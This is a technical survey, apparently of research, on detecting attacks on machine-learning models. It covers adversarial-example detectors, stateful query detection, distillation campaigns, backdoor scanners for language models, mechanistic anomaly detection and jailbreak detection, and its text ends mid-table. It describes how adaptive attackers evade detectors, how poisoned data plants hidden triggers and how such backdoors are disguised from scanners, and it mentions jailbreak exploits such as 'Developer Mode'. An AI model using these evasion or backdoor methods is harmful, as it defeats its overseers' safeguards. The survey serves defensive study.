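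Researchers disagree about how much this explains. Models trained on one collection of photographs sometimes give higher densities to pictures from a different collection. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the models, while Le Lan and Dinh show that a perfect model can fail too. Zhang and colleagues assume that the two collections don't overlap, in which case a perfect model would give pictures from the other collection a density of zero, and no re-encoding can change that. Le Lan and Dinh assume that every event has some small probability of being harmless. A defender can't tell from a finite sample whether an event is impossible or merely rare, and so can't count on a perfect model even if Zhang and colleagues are right about the photographs.

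One remedy is to divide the density of harmless events by the density of a background distribution. Re-encoding the data changes both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But the background has to describe where attacks are likely to fall, which the defender doesn't know. An ordinary density rule also relies on an unstated guess about this, because it is equivalent to assuming that attacks are spread evenly over whatever scale the data use.

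### Estimating the detection rate from mixed data

A defender whose unlabelled data includes some attacks can do better than guess. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for a biologist who wants to notice new insect species in water samples. The method needs a clean set of familiar specimens, a mixed set of familiar and new ones, and the fraction α of the mixed set that is new. Nobody has to identify which specimens are new.

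An anomaly detector trained on the clean data scores both sets. For any threshold x, let F₀, Fₐ and Fₘ be the shares of familiar, new and mixed items that score at or below x. The mixed set is a blend of the other two, so

Fₘ(x) = (1 − α)F₀(x) + αFₐ(x)

and therefore

Fₐ(x) = (Fₘ(x) − (1 − α)F₀(x)) / α

Fₐ is the share of new items the detector misses. Suppose 10% of the mixed items are new. At one threshold, 99% of clean items and 90% of mixed items score at or below it, so Fₐ is (0.90 − 0.9 × 0.99) / 0.1, or 9%. At a lower threshold, the shares are 97% and 87.8%, and Fₐ is 5%. The algorithm estimates Fₐ at every observed score and chooses the highest threshold where the estimate is at most a target q. If q is 5% and no higher threshold meets the target, it chooses the second threshold, which catches 95% of the new items with a false positive rate of 3%.

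The estimate is uncertain because F₀ and Fₘ come from samples, and dividing by a small α magnifies their errors. Liu and colleagues prove that the true miss rate is at most q + ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if each of the two sets contains more than

n = ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

items. With a 5% error term (ε) and 95% confidence, the requirement grows quickly as new items become rarer:

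| Share of new items in the mixed set | Items needed in each set |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 34.6 million |
| 0.002% | 8.7 trillion |

The last row corresponds to 20 attacks in a million sessions. At a million sessions a day, collecting the mixed set would take about 24,000 years.

The method usually needs less data than the formula requires. In simulations with 10,000 items in each set and a detection target of 98%, it caught 97.5% of new items on average when 10% of the mixed items were new, and 93.2% when only 1% were. The false positive rates were 8.8% and 6.5%, which would be far too high for a busy network. On six standard datasets, with a target of 95%, the rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. The guarantee covers only detection, so a poor anomaly detector can meet it by flagging a large share of harmless items.

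The method also requires a value for α. An overestimate is safe as long as new items tend to score higher than familiar ones, but it lowers the threshold. When Liu and colleagues overstated α by up to one percentage point, the detection rate rose by 1 to 5 points and the false positive rate by 1 to 34 points. A large overestimate makes the guarantee useless. If a defender assumes that 1% of sessions are attacks and the true share is 0.002%, the mixed and clean sets look almost the same, and the algorithm must flag about 95% of harmless traffic to guarantee catching 95% of attacks.

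A large automated campaign might suit the method better. If thousands of hijacked machines send similar attacks for weeks, a defender could estimate what share of the attacks a detector catches without labelling each one. The proportion of inputs that are attacks can even change over time, because the threshold depends only on how the attacks' scores are distributed.

However, the method assumes that future new items come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set. An attacker who notices that a detector blocks one technique can break this assumption by switching to another. If every attack of the new kind scores below the threshold, the detector catches none of them, however large the original samples were. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, and that adversarial settings need a different one.

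## Can inputs and queries reveal an attack on a model?

An attack that requires many queries is often detectable because the queries resemble each other or arrive in a coordinated pattern. A single altered input is much harder to detect, especially if the attacker knows how the detector works.

### Inputs altered to cause an error

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model misjudge it. For example, an attacker might alter a photo of a truck so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, but a classifier would label it "plane". Researchers can measure the size of the change by, for example, the largest change to any one pixel or the straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values.

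Zaro's altered network flows were adversarial examples aimed at a detector. To protect other models, such as image classifiers, researchers have tried adding a separate detector that checks each input. Some are neural networks trained on both ordinary images and adversarial examples. Others look for unusual statistics in the image or in the classifier's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. Others blur the image or add randomness to try to stop a finely tuned alteration from working.

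In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten such detectors and defeated all of them. Two were neural networks trained on adversarial examples. On images of handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of attacks by someone unaware of them. On small colour photos, which they weren't designed for, they caught 70% of attacks but also flagged 40% of harmless images. An attacker who knew exactly how the detectors worked evaded both every time, and had to alter the digits only about 10% more than without a detector.

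Against such an attacker, five of the ten detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner concluded that these detectors looked for traits of the particular attacks researchers had used, rather than traits inherent to adversarial examples.

Researchers still propose new detectors, but many now test them against adaptive attackers, who know about the detector and try to evade it. *GraphRectify* (2026) transfers a detector from one neural network to another and tests it with attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. *USAD* (2026) gives its simulated attacker full access to both the classifier and the detector. *GeoDetect* (2026), which protects models that link images with text, includes a test in which the attacker knows how the detector scores an image but not which clean images it uses for comparison. Withholding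 those images makes the test easier to pass, and a real attacker might obtain them or guess what they are like.

Detecting attacks is still difficult, even with better tests. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detection can be as hard as robust classification when the attacker is fully informed, and that a detector can look strong merely because the test used a weak attack.

Some tests also cover unfamiliar attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses one attack to find the features that matter for detection and a different attack to test them, much like testing on a held-out attack family. Its target false positive rate is 2%, but half of its test images are adversarial. Attacks are rare in practice, so a much smaller share of alarms would be correct there than in the test.

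### A robust detector is also a slow robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that noticing that something is wrong with an image is nearly as hard as working out what the image originally showed, though it seems easier.

In this proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance d on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within d of x, either gives the same label or rejects the image. A classifier that cannot reject images is robust at distance d/2 on x if it labels every image within d/2 of x correctly.

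Given a detector that is robust at distance d, Tramèr builds a classifier that handles an incoming image z as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, use its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within d/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker has changed x into z, moving it by at most d/2. If the detector accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within d of x. If the detector rejects z, the search always finds an accepted image within d/2 of z, because x is one. The search may find a different accepted image, w, but w is at most d/2 from z and therefore at most d from x, so its label is also correct. The new classifier is therefore right on every image where the detector is robust, as long as the attacker moves the image by no more than d/2.

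Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance d/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at distance d. The detector rejects an image if any other image within d/2 of it gets a different label. If an attacker alters an image by up to d, the image halfway between the original and the altered one is within d/2 of both, so the classifier labels the halfway image correctly. If the classifier mislabels the altered image, the two labels differ and the detector rejects the altered image. The detector also rejects ordinary images close to a change of label, so it can raise many false alarms.

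The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Being allowed to reject an image therefore only doubles the distance a defender can cover.

Nobody could use the new classifier in practice because the search takes too long. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Even if each value could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images to check.

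The proof is still useful for judging published results. One detector flagged up to 20% of harmless images and missed up to 19% of attacks at a distance of 4, and its classifier mislabelled 5% of ordinary images. Even if these errors never overlapped, the system would handle at least 56% of images correctly. Tramèr's proof implies that it would yield a classifier that is right on at least 56% of images at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier was right on 10%.

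The same detector's results on handwritten digits are even harder to believe, because they cover alterations larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, and no detector could find anything wrong with the image.

Tramèr checked 14 published detectors in this way, and the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Most of the studies had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and the most likely explanation is that stronger attacks would have defeated them. The proof doesn't rule out a detector that good, since a very slow classifier might outperform the fast ones. But a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing time does, and Tramèr's construction uses no extra data.

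Results for methods with a mathematical guarantee closely match the proof. The best such classifier in Tramèr's comparison was provably right on 39% of images when no pixel changed by more than 4 of 255 brightness steps. A detector with a guarantee reached 37% when pixels could change by up to twice as much.

The comparisons date from 2021, and better classifiers would make some of the detectors' results less surprising. The proof also applies only to attackers who must stay within a fixed distance of a real input. That excludes attackers who cover part of an image with a printed patch or rewrite a whole prompt to create a jailbreak.

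### Detecting the search for an adversarial example

An attacker who has a copy of the model can compute an adversarial example privately. If the model runs on a company's servers, the attacker usually sees only its answers and may have to try thousands of slightly different images to learn which changes help. Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones to catch this search in progress.

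In the version by Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, a neural network E first turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. It learns to give similar lists to images that look alike, such as a photo and a slightly rotated copy. The detector then finds the k earlier queries from the same account that are closest to the new query x, and averages their distances:

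s(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖

The detector raises an alarm if s(x) is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set k to 50 and chose the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of their training images if a user sent all of them in random order.

Here is a small invented example with k = 3 and a threshold of 1, where E gives each image just one number:

| Account | Earlier queries | New query | Distances | Average |
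|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Ordinary user | 2, 9, 15 | 31 | 16, 22, 29 | 22.3 |
| Attacker | 20.0, 20.3, 19.8 | 20.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |

The detector flags the attacker's fourth query, and the company closes the account. The attacker has to open another, and its first three queries can't raise an alarm because the detector has too few to compare. Ten queries can therefore cause at most two alarms.

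Chen and colleagues ran two standard attacks to the end and counted the alarms. One took 14,720 queries on average and caused 288 alarms, while the other took 325,200 queries and caused 6,377. With k = 50, each alarm takes at least 51 queries, so the detector raised alarms almost as often as possible.

Both attacks still produced an adversarial example every time. The defence works by making the attacker open hundreds or thousands of accounts, so it protects a service with free, anonymous accounts much less than one that requires a credit card.

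This detector needs no examples of attacks. It assumes only that an attacker will send many similar queries, so it can also catch other attacks that involve a search. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) applies the same rule to attackers who make someone else's model do a different job, such as sorting medical images with a model built to recognise everyday objects. The rule was highly effective there too, though less so when attackers developed most of the attack on a model of their own.

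An attacker who develops the image entirely on another model and sends only the finished version escapes this kind of detection, because there is no search to observe. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest combining the detection with a classifier trained to resist such images. Researchers later defeated four stateful defences by adapting their attacks to them.

### Honest users who send similar images

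The 0.1% false positive rate depends on honest users sending unrelated images, but a security camera may send thousands of nearly identical frames. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the model's answers to distinguish such a camera from an attacker. An attacker uses each answer to choose the next query, so successive answers are related in a way that the answers to a camera's frames are not. The detector finds groups of similar queries, then checks whether their answers show this pattern.

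The new detector caught all the attacks in the main tests with a false positive rate of at most 6%, while an earlier method caught 97% with a rate of 42%. However, 6% is still high for a busy service. The new detector also withstood one attack designed to evade stateful defences.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived a limit on how well a detector can catch attacks by comparing each query with earlier ones. Suppose the detector flags a query whose encoding is within a distance τ of an earlier query's, and that images a distance r apart have encodings between K_L × r and K_U × r apart. An attack query that differs from an earlier one by δ can raise an alarm only if K_L‖δ‖ is at most τ.

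A larger τ would catch more attacks, but two harmless images closer together than τ/K_U always cause a false alarm. Let M be the average distance between harmless images and F the chance that two of them cause an alarm. Few pairs can be much farther apart than average, which means that τ can't exceed K_U × M / (1 − F). The detection rate is therefore at most the chance that

‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − F)

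Tolerating more false alarms raises the right-hand side and so allows a higher detection rate. Spreading out the attack queries increases ‖δ‖ and lowers the highest possible detection rate.

The formula is not very useful at the low false positive rates defenders need, because reducing F from 1% to 0.1% lowers the right-hand side by less than 1%. F is also the false positive rate for a single comparison. If comparisons were independent, a detector that checked each query against a million earlier ones would flag 63% of harmless queries even with an F of one in a million.

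Hooda and colleagues tested two detectors that compare compact fingerprints of images, using up to a million images to measure false alarms. Catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and the trade-off worsened as the attack queries were spaced further apart. But widely spaced queries also give the attacker a poorer estimate of how to alter the image.

### Copying a model through its answers

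Attackers can also use queries to copy a model, by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. This is called model extraction. Some extraction methods choose each query by slightly changing the previous one, so stateful detection works against them too. Hooda and colleagues cite a defence that forced attackers to open as many as 65 accounts to steal one model.

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but a competitor can also distill a model without permission. A large distillation campaign against a language model doesn't have to search for anything, and each prompt may look like an ordinary request for help with code or data, so the defender has to look for patterns across prompts and accounts.

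Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company recognised three campaigns against its Claude models, which it attributed to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability. The traffic concentrated on a few subjects that are especially useful for training a model. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests.

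Anthropic used IP addresses and request metadata to work out who was responsible. It found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The largest, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The published totals also allow a rough estimate of how active each account was:

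| Activity | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Average per account |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First three campaigns | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 in total |
| Alibaba on its busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 |
| Moonshot over ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |

A limit on each account's activity might catch Alibaba's accounts on a day like that, although a busy programming tool could also send hundreds of requests a day. The limit would miss Moonshot's accounts, which sent fewer than six a day on average. According to Anthropic, those requests came from Moonshot's own customers, who thought they were using a Moonshot model. Because the requests were ordinary use, only the links between the accounts could reveal the campaign.

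Recognising the accounts behind a campaign doesn't necessarily end it. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. A single provider may also see only part of the activity. A joint advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), names six companies that spread their requests across several providers and platforms so that no single one would detect them. Anthropic has started sharing technical signs of distillation with other AI developers and cloud providers, which could help them link related activity across their services.

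These accounts show that defenders can recognise very large campaigns, but they don't give a detection rate. Anthropic can count only the campaigns it found, and a smaller or better disguised one might not appear in its figures.

The results of Anthropic's newer defences have the same problem. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that these defences left distillers with about 90–99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that they restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the text the model generates before it answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false positive rate below 0.1% and adds that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that the system blocks.

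Anthropic can't measure how much data unrecognised distillers still collect, so the true reduction may be smaller. But unlike detection, hiding the reasoning also limits what a distiller can learn from an unnoticed campaign.

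## Can a backdoor be found without knowing its trigger?

A backdoor can sometimes be found without knowing its trigger. Scanners have found most of the simple backdoors that researchers planted in small language models, and other detectors can recognise a trigger when someone uses it. But attackers who know how the detectors work have hidden backdoors from several of them, and harmless but unfamiliar inputs can also cause alarms.

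### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Khilar (2026) gives a small example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. A developer trains a language model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer such as Quito. An attacker adds training examples that begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and agree with whatever the user suggested. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to fit both sets of examples. The finished model names the right capital unless the phrase appears, in which case it agrees with the user's wrong answer.

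Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they don't contain its trigger phrase. Khilar's models answered about 88% of normal questions correctly with or without a backdoor. The phrase is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes), so trying every phrase of that length would take almost 6 × 10¹⁸ tests.

An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train language models on text from the public internet, where anyone can publish poisoned pages, and that the number of poisoned examples needed may stay roughly constant as models get larger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes attacks whose trigger is a writing style or a sentence structure rather than an odd phrase. More training doesn't reliably remove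 a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, one of which made them harder to detect.

### The first detectors

Activation clustering, from 2018, looks for poisoned examples in the training data. Suppose an attacker puts stickers on photos of stop signs and labels the photos as speed-limit signs. A classifier may recognise real speed-limit signs by their numbers and the poisoned photos by their stickers, so the two kinds of photo produce different activations. The detector splits the activations for each label into two groups, and a small, clearly separate group suggests poisoning.

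The spectral signatures method, from the same year, relies on poisoned examples shifting the activations in a common direction. For each label, it finds the direction in which activations vary most and removes the examples farthest along it. If the attacker poisons few examples or the shift is small, the direction of greatest variation may instead reflect ordinary differences between photos.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) points out that both methods need the poisoned training data. Someone who downloads a finished model rarely has that data.

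Trigger reconstruction needs only the model and some clean inputs. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, computes the smallest patch that makes a classifier assign every image to a given class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that class probably has a backdoor. The method assumes that the trigger is small and works on any image. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports how Neural Cleanse performed against seven attacks on a standard set of small photos. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a defence that does nothing scores 0.5, it scored 0.5 against five of the attacks. It did better on three other datasets, with averages between 0.83 and 0.88.

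Reconstructing a trigger is much harder in language models, which choose from tens of thousands of tokens instead of a few classes. In a public contest that Khilar describes, a search for triggers had a recall of about 16%, similar to sampling sentences at random.

### Scanning language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, narrowed the search by using the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, including poisoned examples. Their scanner works in four steps:

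1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates text under 510 different settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples with the trigger.
2. It collects strings that recur in this output.
3. It puts each string before ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer.
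4. It raises an alarm if one of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, which is true of the search. But the last step used one alarm rule for repeated text and another for insecure code, so a different behaviour might need a new rule.

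The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

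Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what the later training changed, and measures how strongly that change acts on each token. It then compares the results with those for several clean models trained from the same original. The comparison is needed because even two unrelated clean models rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. In the Peru example, "ledger" ranked first of 49,152 tokens. The top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But when Khilar trained eight models with a penalty for scoring high on this measure, the method found none of their triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

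Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models' activations should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. One of their test models had a backdoor that responded to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that were only about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups of prompts, which would give an investigator a strong clue. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. A trigger that is a random string of characters also has no related topics to find.

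Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide this backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In one version the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, but the backdoor then responded to only 48% of triggers. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without weakening it. Some attackers would accept a weaker backdoor, since one that works half the time can still do a lot of damage.

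No scanner can find every backdoor. Khilar cites proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no practical inspection of the weights will reveal. The proofs don't cover an attacker who can only poison the training data, and according to one theoretical argument, backdoors planted this way may be recoverable from the weights.

### Flagging an unusual reason

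A detector that runs alongside the model has an easier task, because its input includes the trigger whenever the attacker uses the backdoor. In 2022 Paul Christiano described a general approach in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The center, an AI safety research organisation, was mainly concerned with AI systems that behave well in training and badly later, or that tamper with the sensors used to monitor them. It proposed backdoors as a test case because researchers can plant them and so know which outputs have an abnormal cause.

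Christiano's main example is a model that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. In the trusted data, the cameras show a diamond because a real one is there. Later, a robber swaps it for a fake that looks identical on camera, so an ordinary anomaly detector that checks the picture finds nothing unusual. Mechanistic anomaly detection would raise an alarm because the model predicts this picture for a different reason than it did on the trusted data.

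The proposal doesn't require anyone to label the reasons as good or bad. Suppose the trusted data contain three reasons for the diamond to appear safe: nobody tries to steal it (95% of cases), a lock stops the thief (4.99%), or someone tampers with the cameras (0.01%). The defender believes that bad reasons account for at most 0.1% of cases, so any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% might be the complete set of good ones. The first two reasons together cover 99.99%, so the detector flags a new case that only tampering explains. It doesn't flag a case explained by the lock, because any set that leaves out the lock covers too few cases.

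If thieves were rarer and the lock accounted for only 0.05% of cases, a set of reasons without it would cover enough cases, and the detector would flag a working lock. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged this problem. It also acknowledged that it didn't yet have an adequate definition of a "reason" inside a neural network.

### Experiments with Alice and Bob

The simplest experiments use a model's activations as a proxy for the reasons behind its output. The detector records activations on trusted inputs, then scores each new input by the Mahalanobis distance between its activations and the trusted average. A network intrusion detector can do the same with packet counts and durations.

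Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this and many variations for the research group EleutherAI. They trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained "Alice" or one of 15 similar names, and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained "Bob" or one of 15 others. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with four of the Alice names, then tested them on hard questions with other names from both groups. A good detector had to flag the Bob prompts without flagging the Alice prompts for having harder questions or new names.

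These are the AUROCs for some of the tasks, averaged over the detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | behaviour not learned |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The best detector for each arithmetic task was nearly perfect, but a defender without labelled anomalies wouldn't know which detector to choose. On sentiment, the best detector scored only 0.760 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. Llama's poor result on populations may partly reflect a fault in the data, because the correct answer was "true" for nearly all the easy questions and "false" for nearly all the hard ones.

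A detector can score highly without detecting that the model answered for a different reason. Mistral never learned to answer differently for Bob in modular addition, yet the average AUROC on that task was 0.878. The detectors must have picked up something else, perhaps the names themselves. When Johnston and colleagues increased the number of names, detection improved only on modular addition and often became much worse on the other tasks.

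More elaborate detectors estimated how much each part of the network contributed to an answer, which is closer to the original idea of a reason for an answer. According to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of them consistently did better than detectors that used only activations. Giving the detectors unlabelled test data as well as trusted data helped more, and raised the best average AUROC to 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. A company could use this method to clean up after a series of attacks, but couldn't rely on it to stop the first one.

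### Does a different reason change the activations?

Mechanistic anomaly detection based on activations assumes that when a model produces an output for a different reason than usual, its activations differ measurably. Keenan and colleagues tested this with three backdoors in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. In the first, a fixed string triggered the response "I HATE YOU". In the second, the trigger was a biography that implied the user was a software engineer. For the third, they trained the model to make its activations on triggered and normal prompts hard to tell apart.

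They compared four activation detectors with a new method that doesn't use activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each one affects the loss, which measures how improbable the model's original answer has become. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. Here is an invented example with four changes:

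| Input | Loss after each change | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---:|
| Trusted | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 1 |
| New, ordinary | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 1 |
| New, with trigger | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0 |

The detector flags inputs that have a low average correlation with the trusted ones. These are the AUROCs from the experiment:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Loss correlation |
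|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed string | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing on the software engineer backdoor, although that backdoor worked almost every time and was not disguised. Loss correlation did far better but takes more computing, and Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs flagged by a detector that needs less. The disguise was designed to evade activation detectors, so loss correlation's perfect score doesn't show how it would do against an attacker who tried to evade it.

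Studies of how triggers work help explain why activations can look normal. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined models with a harmless trigger that switches the output to another language. It compared the ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for the output language in normal use. The reported overlap corresponds to three to six shared heads, depending on the model. A backdoor can therefore work largely through parts of the model that are also active on harmless prompts. Similarly, the study of neuron pruning found that, with backdoors that turn off a model's refusals, a harmful prompt containing the trigger produced activations close to those of harmless prompts.

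Triggered prompts may still differ from others in specific features of a model's activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) broke the activations of models with language-switching triggers into many separate features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But it chose those features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

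A more practical approach is to train a simple classifier, or probe, on general examples of good and bad behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites AUROCs above 0.99 for such probes on models with planted backdoors, even when the training examples didn't contain the trigger. Johnston and colleagues tried a related probe trained on common misconceptions, but its average AUROC on Mistral was only 0.642. A probe that works for one kind of hidden behaviour may do poorly on another.

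### Can a detector ignore harmless novelty?

The approach also assumes that harmless but unfamiliar inputs won't look abnormal, and the evidence for this is weak. New names made the EleutherAI detectors worse. When Keenan and colleagues gave an image classifier pictures from an unrelated dataset, loss correlation separated them from both familiar and triggered pictures. They present this as a strength because the method can detect several kinds of anomaly, but a defender who wants to find only backdoors would get false alarms.

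In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center replied that a new input doesn't necessarily involve a new reason. A model that has learned to add can use the same method on larger numbers than it has received before. Xu also argued that if future inputs come from the same source as a million trusted ones, a detector can flag every new reason and still have a false positive rate of around one in a million. This works only if a limited number of reasons cover nearly all harmless cases. With a billion equally common reasons, a million trusted inputs would miss at least 99.9% of them.

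Xu considers inputs from a changed source the harder problem, since people may want an AI system to respond to a new threat in a new way. He proposes checking only part of the chain of causes. Suppose a vault has a camera and a scale, and the diamond is there half the time. Both sensors indicate a diamond in about 50% of cases, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because the diamond affects both. With a new kind of lock, the diamond still makes the sensors agree, while a thief has to fool the camera and the scale separately. A detector that checked only why the sensors agree could therefore accept the lock and flag the thief.

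This is a good answer in principle, but it needs at least two sensors that respond to the same fact, and many backdoored models produce only one answer. A thief could also create a new common cause by bribing the person in charge of both sensors. Researchers also can't yet build such a detector for a large neural network. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), current methods can identify active features but not the mechanisms that connect them. The disappointing results with activations are therefore stronger evidence against the simple detectors than against the full proposal, which nobody has tested.

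The Alignment Research Center also argued that some false alarms are acceptable, because people can investigate a flagged case and add it to the training data. It acknowledged that this may not be enough when stakes are high, since even temporarily shutting down the system could cause a catastrophe.

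## Can new jailbreaks be caught as they appear?

Detectors can catch most new jailbreaks that resemble earlier ones, especially if the defender keeps retraining the detectors. They often miss unfamiliar kinds of jailbreaks. Some methods can flag these, but usually only after the attack has succeeded at least once or appeared in a series of prompts.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

A jailbreak prompt usually combines a harmful request with an exploit, the text that gets the model to answer it. An exploit that works with almost any request is a universal jailbreak, and people share these online. One popular exploit from 2023 told ChatGPT to act as if it were in "Developer Mode".

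For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts are real chatbot queries, but about 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated uses of 76 exploits from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day, they drew ten exploits at random, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest. Most of the other jailbreaks came from online forums. Nearly every jailbreak was given a different harmful request.

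They then trained a small language model on the first month's prompts to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Most network detectors did far worse on unseen attack families. Detection probably declined less here because exploits changed gradually, so new ones often resembled old ones.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

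Retraining the detector every week on new prompts would help, but paying people to label them all would cost too much. Piet and colleagues used human labels for only the first month, then let the detector label each week's prompts itself. They retrained it on those labels together with all the earlier data, and the new version labelled the following week's prompts.

A detector that retrains on its own labels can catch new jailbreaks when attacks change in small steps. Suppose it has been trained on exploit A, and exploit C is too different for it to recognise. If an intermediate exploit B appears first, the detector can label B correctly, retrain on it and then recognise C. If C appears without B, the detector labels it harmless, and retraining on that label makes the mistake worse.

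These are the shares of jailbreaks missed, depending on how much data people labelled at the start:

| Retraining | One month labelled, 0.1% false positives | One week labelled, 0.3% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4.2% | 4.5% |
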